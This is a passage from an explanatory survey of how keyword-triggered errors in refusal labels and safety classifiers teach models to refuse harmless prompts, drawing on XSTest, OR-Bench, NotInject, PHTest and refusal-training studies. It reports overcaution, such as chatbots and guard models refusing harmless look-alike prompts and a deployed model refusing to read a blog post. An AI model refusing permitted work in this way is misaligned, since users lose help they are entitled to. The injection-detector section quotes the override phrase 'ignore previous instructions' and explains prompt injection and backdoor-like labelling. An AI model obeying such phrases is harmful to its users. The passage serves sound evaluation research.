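These experiments also suggest that the loss on each training example can be used to tell which kind of error a labeller makes. The loss is high when the student gives the training label a low probability. Suppose a student has trained briefly on refusal labels and gives "What is the capital of France?" a 5% chance of "refuse". If a random flip has marked the question "refuse", the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3. If the student has learned to predict "refuse" from the word "kill" and gives the Python question a 90% chance of refusal, the loss on that wrong label is only about 0.1, close to the loss on a correct one.

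Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues recorded the loss on every training example when they stopped training. They used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well a high loss identified a wrong label. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen correct one. It is 100% if the losses separate the two perfectly and 50% if they do no better than chance.

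The AUC was above 90% on the English news with 70% random errors, but much lower on the Hausa and Yorùbá headlines, where BERT fitted wrong labels about as fast as correct ones. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues suggest that errors that depend on the text may be easier to fit.

The test relies on a period in training when the student has learned the general pattern but not the exceptions. *Reason to Rote* (2025) shows this period in language models trained on four-digit addition with some wrong answers. After 4,000 training steps, the models gave the correct sum for nearly all problems whose training answers were wrong. After about 5,000 steps, they began to memorise the wrong answers. Measuring the losses too late would therefore make random errors look like correct labels.

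A developer could hand-check a sample of refusal labels, train the student briefly on all the labels, and compute the AUC for the sample. A high AUC would suggest that most of the errors follow no pattern the student can learn. An AUC near 50% would suggest that the student is learning the errors as a pattern, although it could also mean that the student hasn't learned the task yet or has already memorised all the labels.

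The test is harder to interpret without checked labels. Garg and colleagues fit two overlapping curves to the losses, one for labels that are probably correct and one for labels that are probably wrong. This works when random errors form a separate cluster with high losses. If there is no separate cluster, the labels could be nearly perfect or contain many errors that the student has learned.

Training methods that discard or down-weight labels with high losses have the same weakness. One such method, co-teaching, trains two networks that pick low-loss examples for each other. On film reviews with 45% of labels flipped at random, it raised accuracy from 80.1% to 83.8%. On the Hausa headlines, it lowered accuracy from 47.0% to 31.7%, even though the researchers had supplied the true error rate. If a reviewer corrected a few labels on harmless questions containing "kill" in a refusal dataset,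 such a filter could discard the corrections, because they would contradict the rule the student had learned and have some of the highest losses.

### The same errors with and without the word

Dong and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct comparison of random and keyword errors. They labelled documents with short lists of seed words, as in the "windows" example, and trained BERT on the labels. For the control, they randomly flipped some of the same documents' true labels, matching the overall error rate, the error rate in each class and how often each class was mislabelled as each other class. The two sets of labels differed only in whether a word in the document predicted the error.

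They then ranked the labels by the classifier's confidence in them and kept different fractions from the top. With random flips, the classifier's confidence separated correct labels from wrong ones well. With seed-word labels, the classifier was often highly confident in wrong labels, so the selected labels contained more errors. The loss test showed the same effect, but its differences in language, size and class balance are absent here. But this comparison measures how well the classifier's confidence identifies wrong labels, not how accurate the trained classifier is on new documents.

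To check that the seed words caused the problem, the researchers deleted them from the documents and retrained the classifier on the same labels. Its confidence then distinguished correct labels from wrong ones much better. On the discussion-group posts sorted into five broad topics, 12.5% of the seed-word labels were wrong, and a classifier trained on all the labels was 80.1% accurate. Deleting the seed words, keeping the half of the labels with the highest confidence and retraining on those raised accuracy to 86.4%. A classifier trained on only the correct labels reached 90.6%.

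The researchers also tried deleting words at random, for cases where nobody knows which words the labeller reacted to. If a text has *n*ₛ seed words and *n*꜀ other words that indicate its class, and each word is deleted with probability *p*, then the chance of deleting every seed word while keeping at least one useful word is

*p*^*n*ₛ × (1 − *p*^*n*꜀)

The best *p* is often around 0.9, so the student trains on texts with most of their words missing. For a typical news article in the paper's data, with one seed word and 27 useful ones, the formula gives about an 85% chance of success. Random deletion did about as well as deleting only the seed words.

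When the researchers deleted words at random but always kept the seed words, accuracy was much lower. The two versions differed by only one or two words per document, so most of the benefit came from removing the seed words.

The remedy would be harder to use on refusal labels because prompts are short. "How do I kill a Python process?" has one trigger word and perhaps two useful ones, "Python" and "process", so the formula gives at best a 38% chance of success. Deleting the trigger can also remove the evidence of harm. A news article about computers is still clearly about computers without the word "windows", but "How do I kill my neighbour?" without "kill" could be almost any question about a neighbour.

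Dong and colleagues compare seed-word labels to a backdoor attack, in which someone inserts a chosen word into training documents and changes their labels so that the trained model reacts to the word. A refusal word list could have the same effect by accident.

### Pretraining and a few correct labels

Pretraining gives a student some protection against learning the rules' mistakes. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained three versions of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on labels written mostly by simple rules. One version had seen only 1 million words in pretraining, another 10 million, and the standard version thousands of times more. The two versions with little pretraining fitted the rules' labels faster than the true ones and struggled to beat the rules at any point. Early in training, the standard version agreed with the true labels more often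 than with the rules' labels. With more training, it repeated more of the rules' mistakes.

A developer therefore needs correct labels to decide when to stop training. Across eight datasets, all five training methods beat the rules when the researchers used correct labels to choose the stopping point and other settings. When the researchers used labels written by the same rules, the methods barely beat the rules and did no better than with randomly chosen settings. This fits the theory that noisy held-out labels can be used to detect memorised flips but not learned keyword errors.

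Correct labels helped more when the researchers trained on them directly. For most of the datasets, a model trained only on correct labels outperformed the more elaborate methods once it had more than ten examples per class. When the researchers trained a student model on the rules' labels first and then on a few correct ones, accuracy depended on which correct examples they used. It dropped substantially when the rules' labels already matched more than 70% of the correct ones, and was best when they matched about half.

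If a refusal word list labels 90% of prompts correctly, a random sample of 100 checked prompts will contain only about ten that it labels wrongly. Results from Zhu, Shen and colleagues suggest that a sample with many more look-alike prompts should do more to correct the student.

Keyword rules are more useful when a task has many classes. In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested 209 keyword rules that sort bank customers' questions into 77 classes. A model trained only on correct labels needed more than 1,000 of them to match one that also used the rules' labels. On four of six older datasets, most with far fewer classes, it needed fewer than 200. Refusal has only two classes, so it may be closer to the older datasets, although a detailed safety policy can make the decision harder than the number of classes suggests.

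### Evidence from newer models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated Dong and colleagues' matched comparison using a current language model. *AlleNoise* (2024) compares artificial flips with real mistakes on the same text dataset, where the real mistakes are products that users of an online marketplace put in the wrong categories. Classifiers almost never reproduced the wrong labels when the flips followed a simple random pattern. They reproduced 2% to 8% of them with more realistic artificial patterns, and more with the real mistakes. Methods designed to handle noisy labels corrected some of the real mistakes but did not stop classifiers from learning others. These mistakes depend on the text, as keyword errors do, but they did not come from keyword rules.

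*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests only randomly flipped labels, on three language models that were several years old or small. The task was to classify customer reviews as positive or negative. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and from 94.4% to 57.7% for a half-billion-parameter Qwen2. Qwen2 was therefore less accurate than its labels, 60% of which were correct, so the random errors did not average out. Llama-2 did slightly better with 30% of its labels flipped than with none, so the scores were also erratic.

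## Tests of safety classifiers and safety labels for keyword errors

A list of forbidden words makes keyword errors by design, but developers more often label safety data with language models. Some of these are guard models, which companies train to classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe and run alongside a chatbot. Others are general-purpose models that classify text according to a written policy they are given. Neither kind has to rely on particular words in a prompt, so only testing can show whether a model makes keyword errors and how often.

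### Look-alikes and matched pairs

The simplest test gives the labeller harmless prompts that contain a dangerous-sounding word. Errors on these prompts alone don't prove that the word caused them, because a labeller that marks half of all prompts "refuse" will mark half of these "refuse" too. A matched pair gives more information because it keeps the word and changes the harm, as in "kill a Python process" and "kill a person". A labeller that marks the first "answer" and the second "refuse" must be using something besides the word. One that marks both "refuse" may be reacting to the word or may be overcautious in general. A tester can distinguish these by keeping the harm fixed and changing the word. If "kill a Python process" gets "refuse" and "stop a Python process" gets "answer", the word changed the label.

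XSTest uses matched pairs of the first kind. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 harmless questions by hand for each of their ten types, varying the vocabulary so that no single word could dominate a score. They then read the replies of several 2023 chatbots. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22% with its original system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation). It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about dangerous acts in safe settings such as video games, but only 3 of the 25 about public information. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. Changing the written instructions can therefore alter a model's keyword errors without retraining, which matters to developers who turn a general-purpose model into a labeller by writing a policy for it.

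The harmful questions in the pairs help show whether a model that refuses few harmless questions can tell them from harmful ones or rarely refuses anything. Mistral 7B fully refused only 0.8% of the harmless questions, but also only 23.5% of the harmful ones. GPT-4 distinguished them much better, fully refusing 6.4% of the harmless questions and 97.5% of the harmful ones. Of its 16 full refusals of harmless questions, 13 concerned the private details of fictional characters.

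Röttger and colleagues also tried a rule that counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". The rule counted 13.2% of GPT-4's replies to harmless questions as refusals, while the human readers counted 8.4%, including partial refusals. For example, the rule wrongly counted an answer about disposing of a dead hamster because the reply began by expressing sympathy.

XSTest soon became too easy for the best models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 could answer nearly all of XSTest's questions. They had a language model write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories. After removing duplicates, they had it rewrite each remaining prompt into five harmless ones that a cautious model might still refuse. For example, a question about killing someone might become a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. Three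 other language models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. An early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49% of the resulting 80,000 prompts, and Claude 2.1 refused 73%.

High refusal rates on OR-Bench partly reflect general caution. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the safe prompts that resemble harmful ones also tended to refuse more of the harmful prompts (rank correlation 0.89). The prompts are not matched pairs, so the scores can't distinguish a reaction to particular words from one to a sensitive topic.

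The refusals do look systematic, though, in that the models probably refused mostly the same prompts each time. On about 1,000 especially difficult prompts, Claude 3 Haiku refused 96.2% when it always gave its most likely reply and 95.5% when it sampled at a temperature of 1. Llama 2 7B refused 87.4% and 85.5%. If these models had refused each prompt with a probability of, say, 70%, sampling would have lowered the rates far more.

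### Detectors that react to "ignore"

The most detailed test of keyword errors in classifiers comes from a related task, detecting prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the text that a chatbot processes, often with a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions". Several companies offer small classifiers that detect these attacks. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) suspected that many of these classifiers had learned to react to the word "ignore" itself.

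To test this, Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, and picked out words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed irrelevant words, leaving 113. A language model wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, with 113 sentences for each number, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. A classifier trained on such data could benefit from using words chosen this way as a shortcut.

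The table gives the percentage of prompts that each system classified correctly. The last two columns come from PINT, a benchmark by the security company Lakera, which also makes one of the detectors.

| System | NotInject, one trigger word | Two | Three | PINT, harmless prompts | PINT, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fmops | 5 | 5 | 6 | 18 | 98 |
| Deepset | 5 | 7 | 4 | 17 | 98 |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 47 | 94 |
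| ProtectAIv2 | 76 | 48 | 46 | 97 | 89 |
| LakeraGuard | 90 | 93 | 80 | 99 | 96 |
| GPT-4o, with instructions | 96 | 86 | 79 | 97 | 92 |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 17 |

Fmops and Deepset were wrong on more than 90% of NotInject, but they were also wrong on more than 80% of the harmless prompts in PINT, so their NotInject scores are weak evidence of keyword errors. ProtectAIv2 provides much better evidence because it wrongly flagged only 3% of PINT's harmless prompts, but 24% of the NotInject prompts with one trigger word and more than half of those with two or three. GPT-4o had a milder form of the same weakness. Llama Guard 3 made almost no mistakes on NotInject, but it is designed to detect harmful content and missed most of the injections.

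The number of trigger words may not explain the whole decline from left to right. In the one-word set, 58 of the 113 prompts were everyday questions and 16 were about technical subjects such as programming. In the three-word set, 19 were everyday questions and 41 were technical. A detector that tends to flag technical language would also do worse on the three-word set.

Li and Liu also examined ProtectAIv2's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the processing of the others. When the input was a question about ignoring a warning in some code, ProtectAIv2 put most of its attention weight on "ignore" and classified the question as an attack. This fits the keyword explanation but doesn't prove it, because removing a word with a high attention weight might not change the classification.

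They next trained their own detector on about 61,000 harmless prompts and 16,000 attacks, then fed it every item in its vocabulary, one word or word fragment at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word the detector flagged by itself had become a trigger. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged words, added these to the training data and retrained from scratch. Accuracy on NotInject rose from 64% to 87%, and the share of attacks caught rose from 76% to 77%. When they instead continued training the old detector with the new sentences, accuracy on NotInject reached only 68%.

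Adding more harmless sentences made the detector miss more attacks. With 2,000, accuracy on NotInject rose to 93%, but the detector caught only 71% of attacks. Before adding harmless sentences, the researchers had added 435 attacks in unusual formats, such as spreadsheets and web pages, to the training data. Accuracy on NotInject fell from 75% to 64%, even though these attacks were correctly labeled. A classifier can thus become more sensitive to keywords without any wrong labels, just as a chatbot can through refusal training.

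### Guard models and language-model judges in 2025 and 2026

In later tests, a trigger word's effect depended on its context. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) placed NotInject's trigger words in harmless requests to six kinds of assistant. ProtectAIv2 wrongly flagged 27% of the requests to a Python programming assistant and 82% of those to a travel assistant. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small general-purpose model used as a judge, was wrong on 63% of the Python requests and on 20% to 30% of the others. GPT-4o's error rate ranged from about 3% to 13%, but GPT-4o also wrote the test prompts, which could have given it an advantage.

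InjecGuard, the detector from Li and Liu's study, wrongly flagged at least 98% of the harmless requests and missed at least 98% of the attacks in five of the six settings. A detector that reacts to keywords would flag most attacks too, so these figures look more like a mistake in the evaluation, such as swapped labels, than a keyword error.

Guards that judge harmful content are more relevant to refusal labels than injection detectors are. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested twelve existing guard models and one of their own, LLaDA-Guard, on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The table shows most of the results, along with each guard's average F1 score on six other safety datasets. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a guard catches most harmful texts and most of the texts it flags are harmful.

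| Guard model | Harmless look-alikes wrongly flagged (%) | Average F1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B (IBM) | 72 | 70 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B (Alibaba) | 32 | 80 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 27 | 82 |
| WildGuard 7B | 23 | 85 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 20 | 83 |
| NemoGuard 8B (NVIDIA) | 20 | 83 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 12 | 85 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 7 | 76 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5 | 78 |
| ShieldGemma 27B (Google) | 2 | 36 |

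Several of the most accurate guards were wrong on about one look-alike in five. Larger models did better within the Granite and Qwen families. ShieldGemma 27B had the fewest false positives, but its low F1 suggests that it flagged very little. The Qwen figures come from the guard's strict setting, which treats its middle category, "controversial", as unsafe. Counting those prompts as safe would produce fewer false positives.

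Doing well on one set of look-alikes doesn't guarantee doing well on another. WildGuard had the highest F1 of any guard on XSTest, 95, but wrongly flagged 23% of PHTest. Work on newer guards has concentrated on XSTest. Arbiter, a guard that reasons about competing hypotheses before giving a verdict, wrongly flagged 12 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts (4.8%), according to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026). *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports an even lower rate for a successor that does this reasoning in its internal activations instead of writing it out. Public test sets can also end up in training data. Li and Liu, for example, trained their injection detector partly on XSTest's prompts, so a good score on XSTest may reflect prior exposure to them.

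Lek and colleagues also ran the guards on NotInject. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard flagged none or almost none of the prompts with one trigger word and about 3% of those with three. Granite Guardian flagged 2% and 11%. These rates are far lower than ProtectAIv2's on the same prompts, probably because words like "ignore" signal an injection but not harmful content. A labeller's trigger words depend on its task and training data, so a test with the wrong words can make a keyword-sensitive labeller look reliable.

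To find when a guard's verdict changes, the researchers also revealed each XSTest prompt from left to right in steps of 10% and recomputed the probability of "unsafe" at each step. For most existing guards, this probability often jumped from low to nearly 1 when a suspicious fragment appeared. In one example, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving it within the prompt could reverse the decision. The jumps show that such fragments have a strong influence, but not every jump is an error, because a partial prompt such as "How do I kill" is reason to be suspicious.

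Lek and colleagues blame keyword errors on the usual training method, in which a guard learns to predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe", and can do so using only a few telltale features. LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how probable the whole prompt would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, and picks the label that makes it more probable. The evidence for their explanation is mixed, because on XSTest LLaDA-Guard's F1 score was only 0.2 points higher than when the same model predicted the label directly. The training data or the underlying model may therefore account for much of its advantage over other guards.

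Errors that depend on a word's position should be harder for a student to copy than those of a plain word list, because the student has to learn when a phrase triggers the guard as well as which phrase does.

### Errors in the labels themselves

Look-alike tests measure how a labeller behaves on prompts that researchers chose to be difficult. An audit compares a sample of a dataset's labels with careful human judgments. Cui and colleagues audited the three models that voted on OR-Bench's prompts. The panel wrongly labelled 4% of the safe prompts toxic and 16% of the toxic prompts safe. Human experts made these mistakes on 5.3% and 8% of the prompts, respectively.

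At these rates, the panel is more likely to mislabel a harmful prompt than a safe one, but which error is more common overall depends on the mix of prompts. The panel's overall accuracy of 93% implies that about three quarters of the sample was safe. At that mix, 100 prompts produce about three false positives and four misses. If 90% of the prompts are safe, 1,000 prompts produce 36 false positives and 16 misses. A developer with mostly safe prompts can therefore get labels whose errors are mainly wrong "refuse" labels.

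Cui and colleagues found that the panel was oversensitive to certain keywords and sometimes flagged prompts that led to safe replies. To correct for this, they had a model without safety training answer each flagged prompt, and they kept the prompt as harmless if the panel judged the answer safe. They don't report how many labels this changed, so the audit doesn't show what share of the panel's errors came from keywords.

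Voting can remove mistakes that only one of the three models makes, but not those that at least two share. OR-Bench put any prompts that still failed in its toxic set. A harmless prompt would have ended up there if the panel reacted to a word in both the prompt and the reply. This could make the benchmark too easy, because it would lack the harmless prompts with the most persistent keyword errors.

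Mu and colleagues' comparison of automatic and human labels has the same gap. A useful audit would also record whether each wrongly labelled prompt contained a dangerous-sounding word and how often correctly labelled harmless prompts contained the same word.

### Classifiers in use

Developers publish little about the false positives of the classifiers they run on real conversations. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that pass requests on some sensitive topics to a less capable model. Anthropic said it had tuned these safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

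This figure means that at most 5% of sessions can contain a false positive, but it doesn't show what share of the triggers were mistakes. For example, if the safeguards trigger in 4% of sessions and 1% of all sessions involve real misuse that they catch, three quarters of the triggers are false positives, although 97% of sessions have none.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new classifier flags harmless requests more often than before during routine coding and debugging. The announcement gives no rate and doesn't explain which features of the requests trigger the flags.

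Сизов (2026), *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch reporting, quotes the security specialist Matt Suiche, who thought that Fable's safeguards at launch were based on keywords. He complained that they treated a request for secure code as cybersecurity work instead of good programming practice. Another researcher, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, found that Fable refused even a request to read a blog post.

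A keyword error could explain these complaints, but so could a classifier that recognises the whole subject of cybersecurity and has a deliberately low threshold. To tell the two apart, a tester could send the same harmless programming request with and without words such as "secure" and "vulnerability", and then send harmless security questions that avoid those words.

### How common keyword errors are in ordinary prompts

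Researchers build look-alike sets to contain the cue, so the error rates on them can't be applied directly to ordinary prompts. Cui and colleagues point out that randomly chosen natural prompts produce very few refusals, so they had to generate difficult ones.

The share of a labeller's false positives that a cue explains depends on three numbers. Let *w* be the share of harmless prompts that contain the cue, *a* the false-positive rate on those prompts and *b* the rate on all other harmless prompts. If the prompts with the cue would otherwise have had the same rate as the rest, the share caused by the cue is

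*w*(*a* − *b*) / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*)

Suppose a labeller is wrong on 20% of harmless prompts that contain a dangerous-sounding word and on 1% of other harmless prompts. If one harmless prompt in ten contains such a word, the higher error rate on those prompts explains about 66% of the false positives. That share falls to about 28% if one in fifty does, and to about 2% if one in a thousand does. The look-alike tests estimate the error rate on harmless prompts with such words (*a*), and usually overestimate it because they select difficult prompts. None of them measures how common these prompts are among the harmless prompts in a developer's own data (*w*).

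The correct label is also less certain for look-alikes than for most prompts. Röttger and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably want a model to refuse "How do I stage a massacre for a TV show?" because users could otherwise disguise harmful requests as fiction. Lek and colleagues avoided such disputes by testing only on the PHTest prompts that annotators had marked harmless, leaving out the controversial ones. When Kholkar and Ahuja had people check GPT-4o's classifications, the people agreed with about 90% of them. A difference of a few percentage points between two guards may therefore depend on a handful of debatable prompts.

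The effect of keyword errors on a student depends more on whether they form a majority in some group of prompts it can recognise than on their overall share. Granite Guardian 2B was wrong on 72% of PHTest, so a student trained on its labels could learn to refuse, in general, harmless prompts that look harmful. Qwen3Guard 8B was wrong on 20%, so "answer" is the most common label for the set as a whole, but the guard could still be wrong nearly every time a prompt contains one of a few words, such as "bomb" or "poison". Published results for the guards give averages over whole test sets or broad categories, not error rates for each word. A developer could find these rates by writing, say, 50 varied harmless prompts for each suspicious word and checking whether the labeller marks more than half of them "refuse".

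## Experiments that train models to refuse

Developers usually turn refusal labels into training data by pairing each prompt marked "refuse" with a reply that declines and each prompt marked "answer" with a helpful reply. The model learns to produce these replies. In several studies from 2026, researchers trained models this way on harmful prompts that were all correctly marked "refuse". The models then also refused harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones.

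### A stock sentence tied to one word

An experiment by Kim and Kim comes closest to training a model to link a keyword with refusal. They fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and no prior instruction or refusal training. The training data combined 1,024 ordinary instruction examples with 256 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Refusals like these usually combine a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that request", with an explanation of what is wrong with the request.

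For this experiment, Kim and Kim began with replies that contained only the explanation. They made five versions of the data, one for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In the "shoot" version, they added the stock sentence to the roughly 51 replies whose prompts contained "shoot" and left the other replies unchanged. The replies in every version still declined every harmful prompt, and the versions differed only in which word came with the stock sentence. Kim and Kim then tested each model on 50 new harmless prompts for each word.

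The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered.

| Word in the harmless prompts | Stock sentence never used | Stock sentence tied to this word | Stock sentence tied to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | 88 | 72 | 88–90 |
| Steal | 64 | 52 | 64–70 |
| Drug | 80 | 70 | 80–86 |
| Kill | 82 | 76 | 80–86 |
| Money | 60 | 36 | 42 |

For four of the words, the model became more reluctant only when the stock sentence was tied to that word. But the rate for "money" dropped from 60% to 42% whichever other word Kim and Kim tied the sentence to, and tying it to "money" itself lowered the rate by only another 6 points. "Money" isn't an alarming word, but it often appears in requests about theft and fraud, so the model may have connected it with refusal indirectly. The experiment doesn't test this.

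With 50 prompts per word, the 6-point drop for "kill" amounts to three prompts. The results from the other models make the pattern more convincing. The rate for the chosen word fell in all 20 combinations of the four models and five words, by an average of 17 points, compared with about 6 points for the other words.

Only 51 of the 1,280 training examples contained the stock refusal, and all 51 involved real harm. A keyword-triggered labeller would also attach refusals to harmless prompts containing "shoot", which should strengthen the link between such words and refusal. Kim and Kim didn't test this, so the size of the extra effect is unknown.

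### What the wording of a refusal teaches

Kim and Kim's main experiment compared whole sets of replies. The table gives the percentage of XSTest's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones that each model answered after training on each set.

| Model | Stock sentence and explanation | Explanation only | Explanation naming the specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 71 | 80 |
| Mistral 7B | 49 | 75 | 83 |
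| Gemma 2 9B | 44 | 68 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37 | 65 | 72 |

These percentages come from a strict judge, a language model that counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any disclaimer, even when the answer followed. For one of the Llama models, this judge counted 71% of replies as answers, compared with 74% for human readers and 81% for a more lenient judge. Safety barely changed between the columns, and on two sets of plainly harmful requests, none of these models complied with more than 8%.

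The last column uses explanations such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal". When Kim and Kim replaced the named act with a phrase like "this kind of behavior", the models answered only 60% to 69% of the look-alikes. This is probably because a model has to work out what the user wants to do before it can write the specific explanation, while a stock sentence fits any prompt that looks suspicious.

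This is a problem for weak refusal labels, because a label contains only "refuse", without a reason. A developer who uses a template to turn such labels into replies gets something like the stock sentence alone. Kim and Kim also tested that version, and the models answered between 31% and 56% of the look-alikes.

Part of the effect comes from repeating the same words, whatever they mean. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation, the Llama model's rate fell from 71% to 44%, almost as low as with the stock refusal. The other three models also became more reluctant, but by less. Replacing the stock sentence with 15 differently worded refusals raised the Llama model's rate from 39% to 55% but did not raise Gemma's.

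Kim and Kim tested which words in a prompt the Llama model relied on by blanking them out one at a time and measuring how its uncertainty about the first word of its reply changed. They then sorted 79 look-alikes by hand according to which words had the most influence. After training with the stock sentence, the most influential words were alarming words in 48 prompts, words with little meaning in 24, and words that carried the sense of the request in 7. After training on explanations alone, words that carried the sense of the request had the most influence in 78 of the 79. The sorting required judgment, and a change in uncertainty doesn't necessarily change the reply, but the result agrees with the keyword experiment.

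When Kim and Kim raised the number of harmful examples from 256 to 2,048, the Llama model trained on the stock sentence alone went from answering 48% of the look-alikes to 16%. With explanations alone, the rate stayed at about 70%. Extra labels help a student overcome random flips, but extra correct refusals only add more examples that pair alarming words with the stock sentence.

A larger student didn't reliably do better either. After training on the stock sentence with an explanation, Llama 3.1 70B answered 50% of the look-alikes and the 8-billion-parameter version answered 39%. After training on the stock sentence alone, the larger model answered 38% and the smaller one answered 48%.

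### How refusal spreads to harmless prompts

Xue and colleagues introduced the term "refusal triggers" for the harmless parts of harmful prompts, and tested directly whether a model learns to refuse those parts. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training prompt and keep everything else. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request to access the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". They kept a rewritten prompt only if GPT-4o answered it.

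They then reworded these remnants in three steps. The first step kept the same people, things and actions but used other words. The second could drop one of these elements, and the third let GPT-4o drop any number of them. They also trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses anything, to refuse. The table shows the percentage of each set that it refused before and after this training.

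| Harmless prompts | Before training | After training on refusals alone | After training on refusals and ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remnants of harmful prompts | 3.63 | 100 | 71.37 |
| Same content in other words | 3.23 | 100 | 70.56 |
| One element dropped | 3.21 | 99.60 | 64.26 |
| Several elements dropped | 2.01 | 96.39 | 45.38 |

The 100% figure may reflect blanket refusal. If every training example ends in a refusal, a model can fit the data perfectly by refusing everything, without learning anything about the prompts. The model also refused 96% of the prompts that had least in common with the training data.

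The last column is better evidence of a learned cue, because ordinary harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training and refusing everything would have been heavily penalized. The refusal rate fell as the prompts moved further from the harmful originals, but rewording the same content lowered it by less than a point. The model seems to have reacted more to what the prompts described than to particular words. A student trained on keyword false positives might likewise learn to avoid the subjects around a word, and a test that changes only the word would then miss part of the damage.

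Training a model to refuse requests on one topic can also make it refuse unrelated requests. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. After training on refusals alone, it refused 85% of such requests, up from 9%. It also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 2%, although these are about things like ending computer processes and killing time.

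Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer an explanation. A training step on one prompt *x* adjusts the model's weights, which also changes its output on every other prompt *x*′. Roughly,

change in the chance of refusing *x*′ ∝ *K*(*x*′, *x*)

where *K* measures how strongly the two prompts' outputs depend on the same weights. If *K* is large for "kill a person" and "kill a Python process", each step that teaches the model to refuse the first also makes it more likely to refuse the second.

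Lu and colleagues estimated *K* for 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts while training a model to refuse, using 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 20,000 ordinary instruction examples. *K* for harmful prompts and look-alikes was high throughout training, so ordinary refusal training did little to help the model separate them. Two of their three models learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusals of look-alikes also rose above 20%. Early in training, even a question about how hurricanes form had about a 10% chance of being refused.

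Their remedy is an extra round of training before refusal training, which pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes. They report fewer false refusals with little loss of safety. However, the look-alikes came from XSTest, which is also one of their five tests of false refusal.

### Harmless examples that match the harmful ones

If refusal spreads through similarity, the harmless examples closest to the harmful prompts should be the most useful. Xue and colleagues tested this by training the uncensored Llama 3 on the same refusals together with either about 22,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, or 248 harmless examples built from the remnants.

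| Test | Before training | With 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions refused (%) | 5 | 57 | 21 |
| School maths problems refused (%) | 0 | 96 | 1 |
| Difficult look-alikes from OR-Bench refused (%) | 17 | 100 | 59 |
| Harmful requests not refused (%) | 86 | 1 | 8 |

The matched set did much better on every kind of harmless prompt with about a ninetieth of the examples. It didn't restore the model's original behaviour, and the model still refused 59% of look-alikes, which is a high rate. The model also answered more harmful requests, as the formula above would predict, because teaching a model to answer a look-alike also makes it more willing to answer similar harmful prompts.

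The comparison may have been unfair to the generic examples. A model trained on 22,000 helpful answers refused 96% of school maths problems, which is surprising, and Lu and colleagues got far milder results with 20,000 examples from the same dataset. The training by Xue and colleagues must have pushed unusually hard towards refusal. They also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", a method that can miscount. But the matched examples still did better in a second model and with two other training methods.

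The training examples had to match closely. When Xue and colleagues trained the model with the most heavily reworded remnants, it refused 60% of general questions instead of 21%, while the share of harmful requests it let through fell from 8% to 4%.

López-Ávila and colleagues reached a similar result with pairs of prompts on the same political topic, one asking for manipulation and the other harmless. Adding such pairs to the training data cut refusals of the harmless prompts in new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, and refusals of the harmful prompts from 91.9% to 87.7%. The first drop is about seven times the second in percentage points, though the pairs may not account for all of the change because the datasets also differed in other ways.

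Both groups took care to label the matched examples correctly. Xue and colleagues checked that GPT-4o would answer each one. If a developer had a keyword-sensitive labeller mark the same prompts, it would add false positives on exactly the prompts where they spread most easily.

### Trigger words in defences against prompt injection

Training against prompt injection can produce the same problem. StruQ and SecAlign fine-tune a chatbot to ignore injected instructions. Their training data is full of typical attack phrases but contains few harmless texts with the same words.

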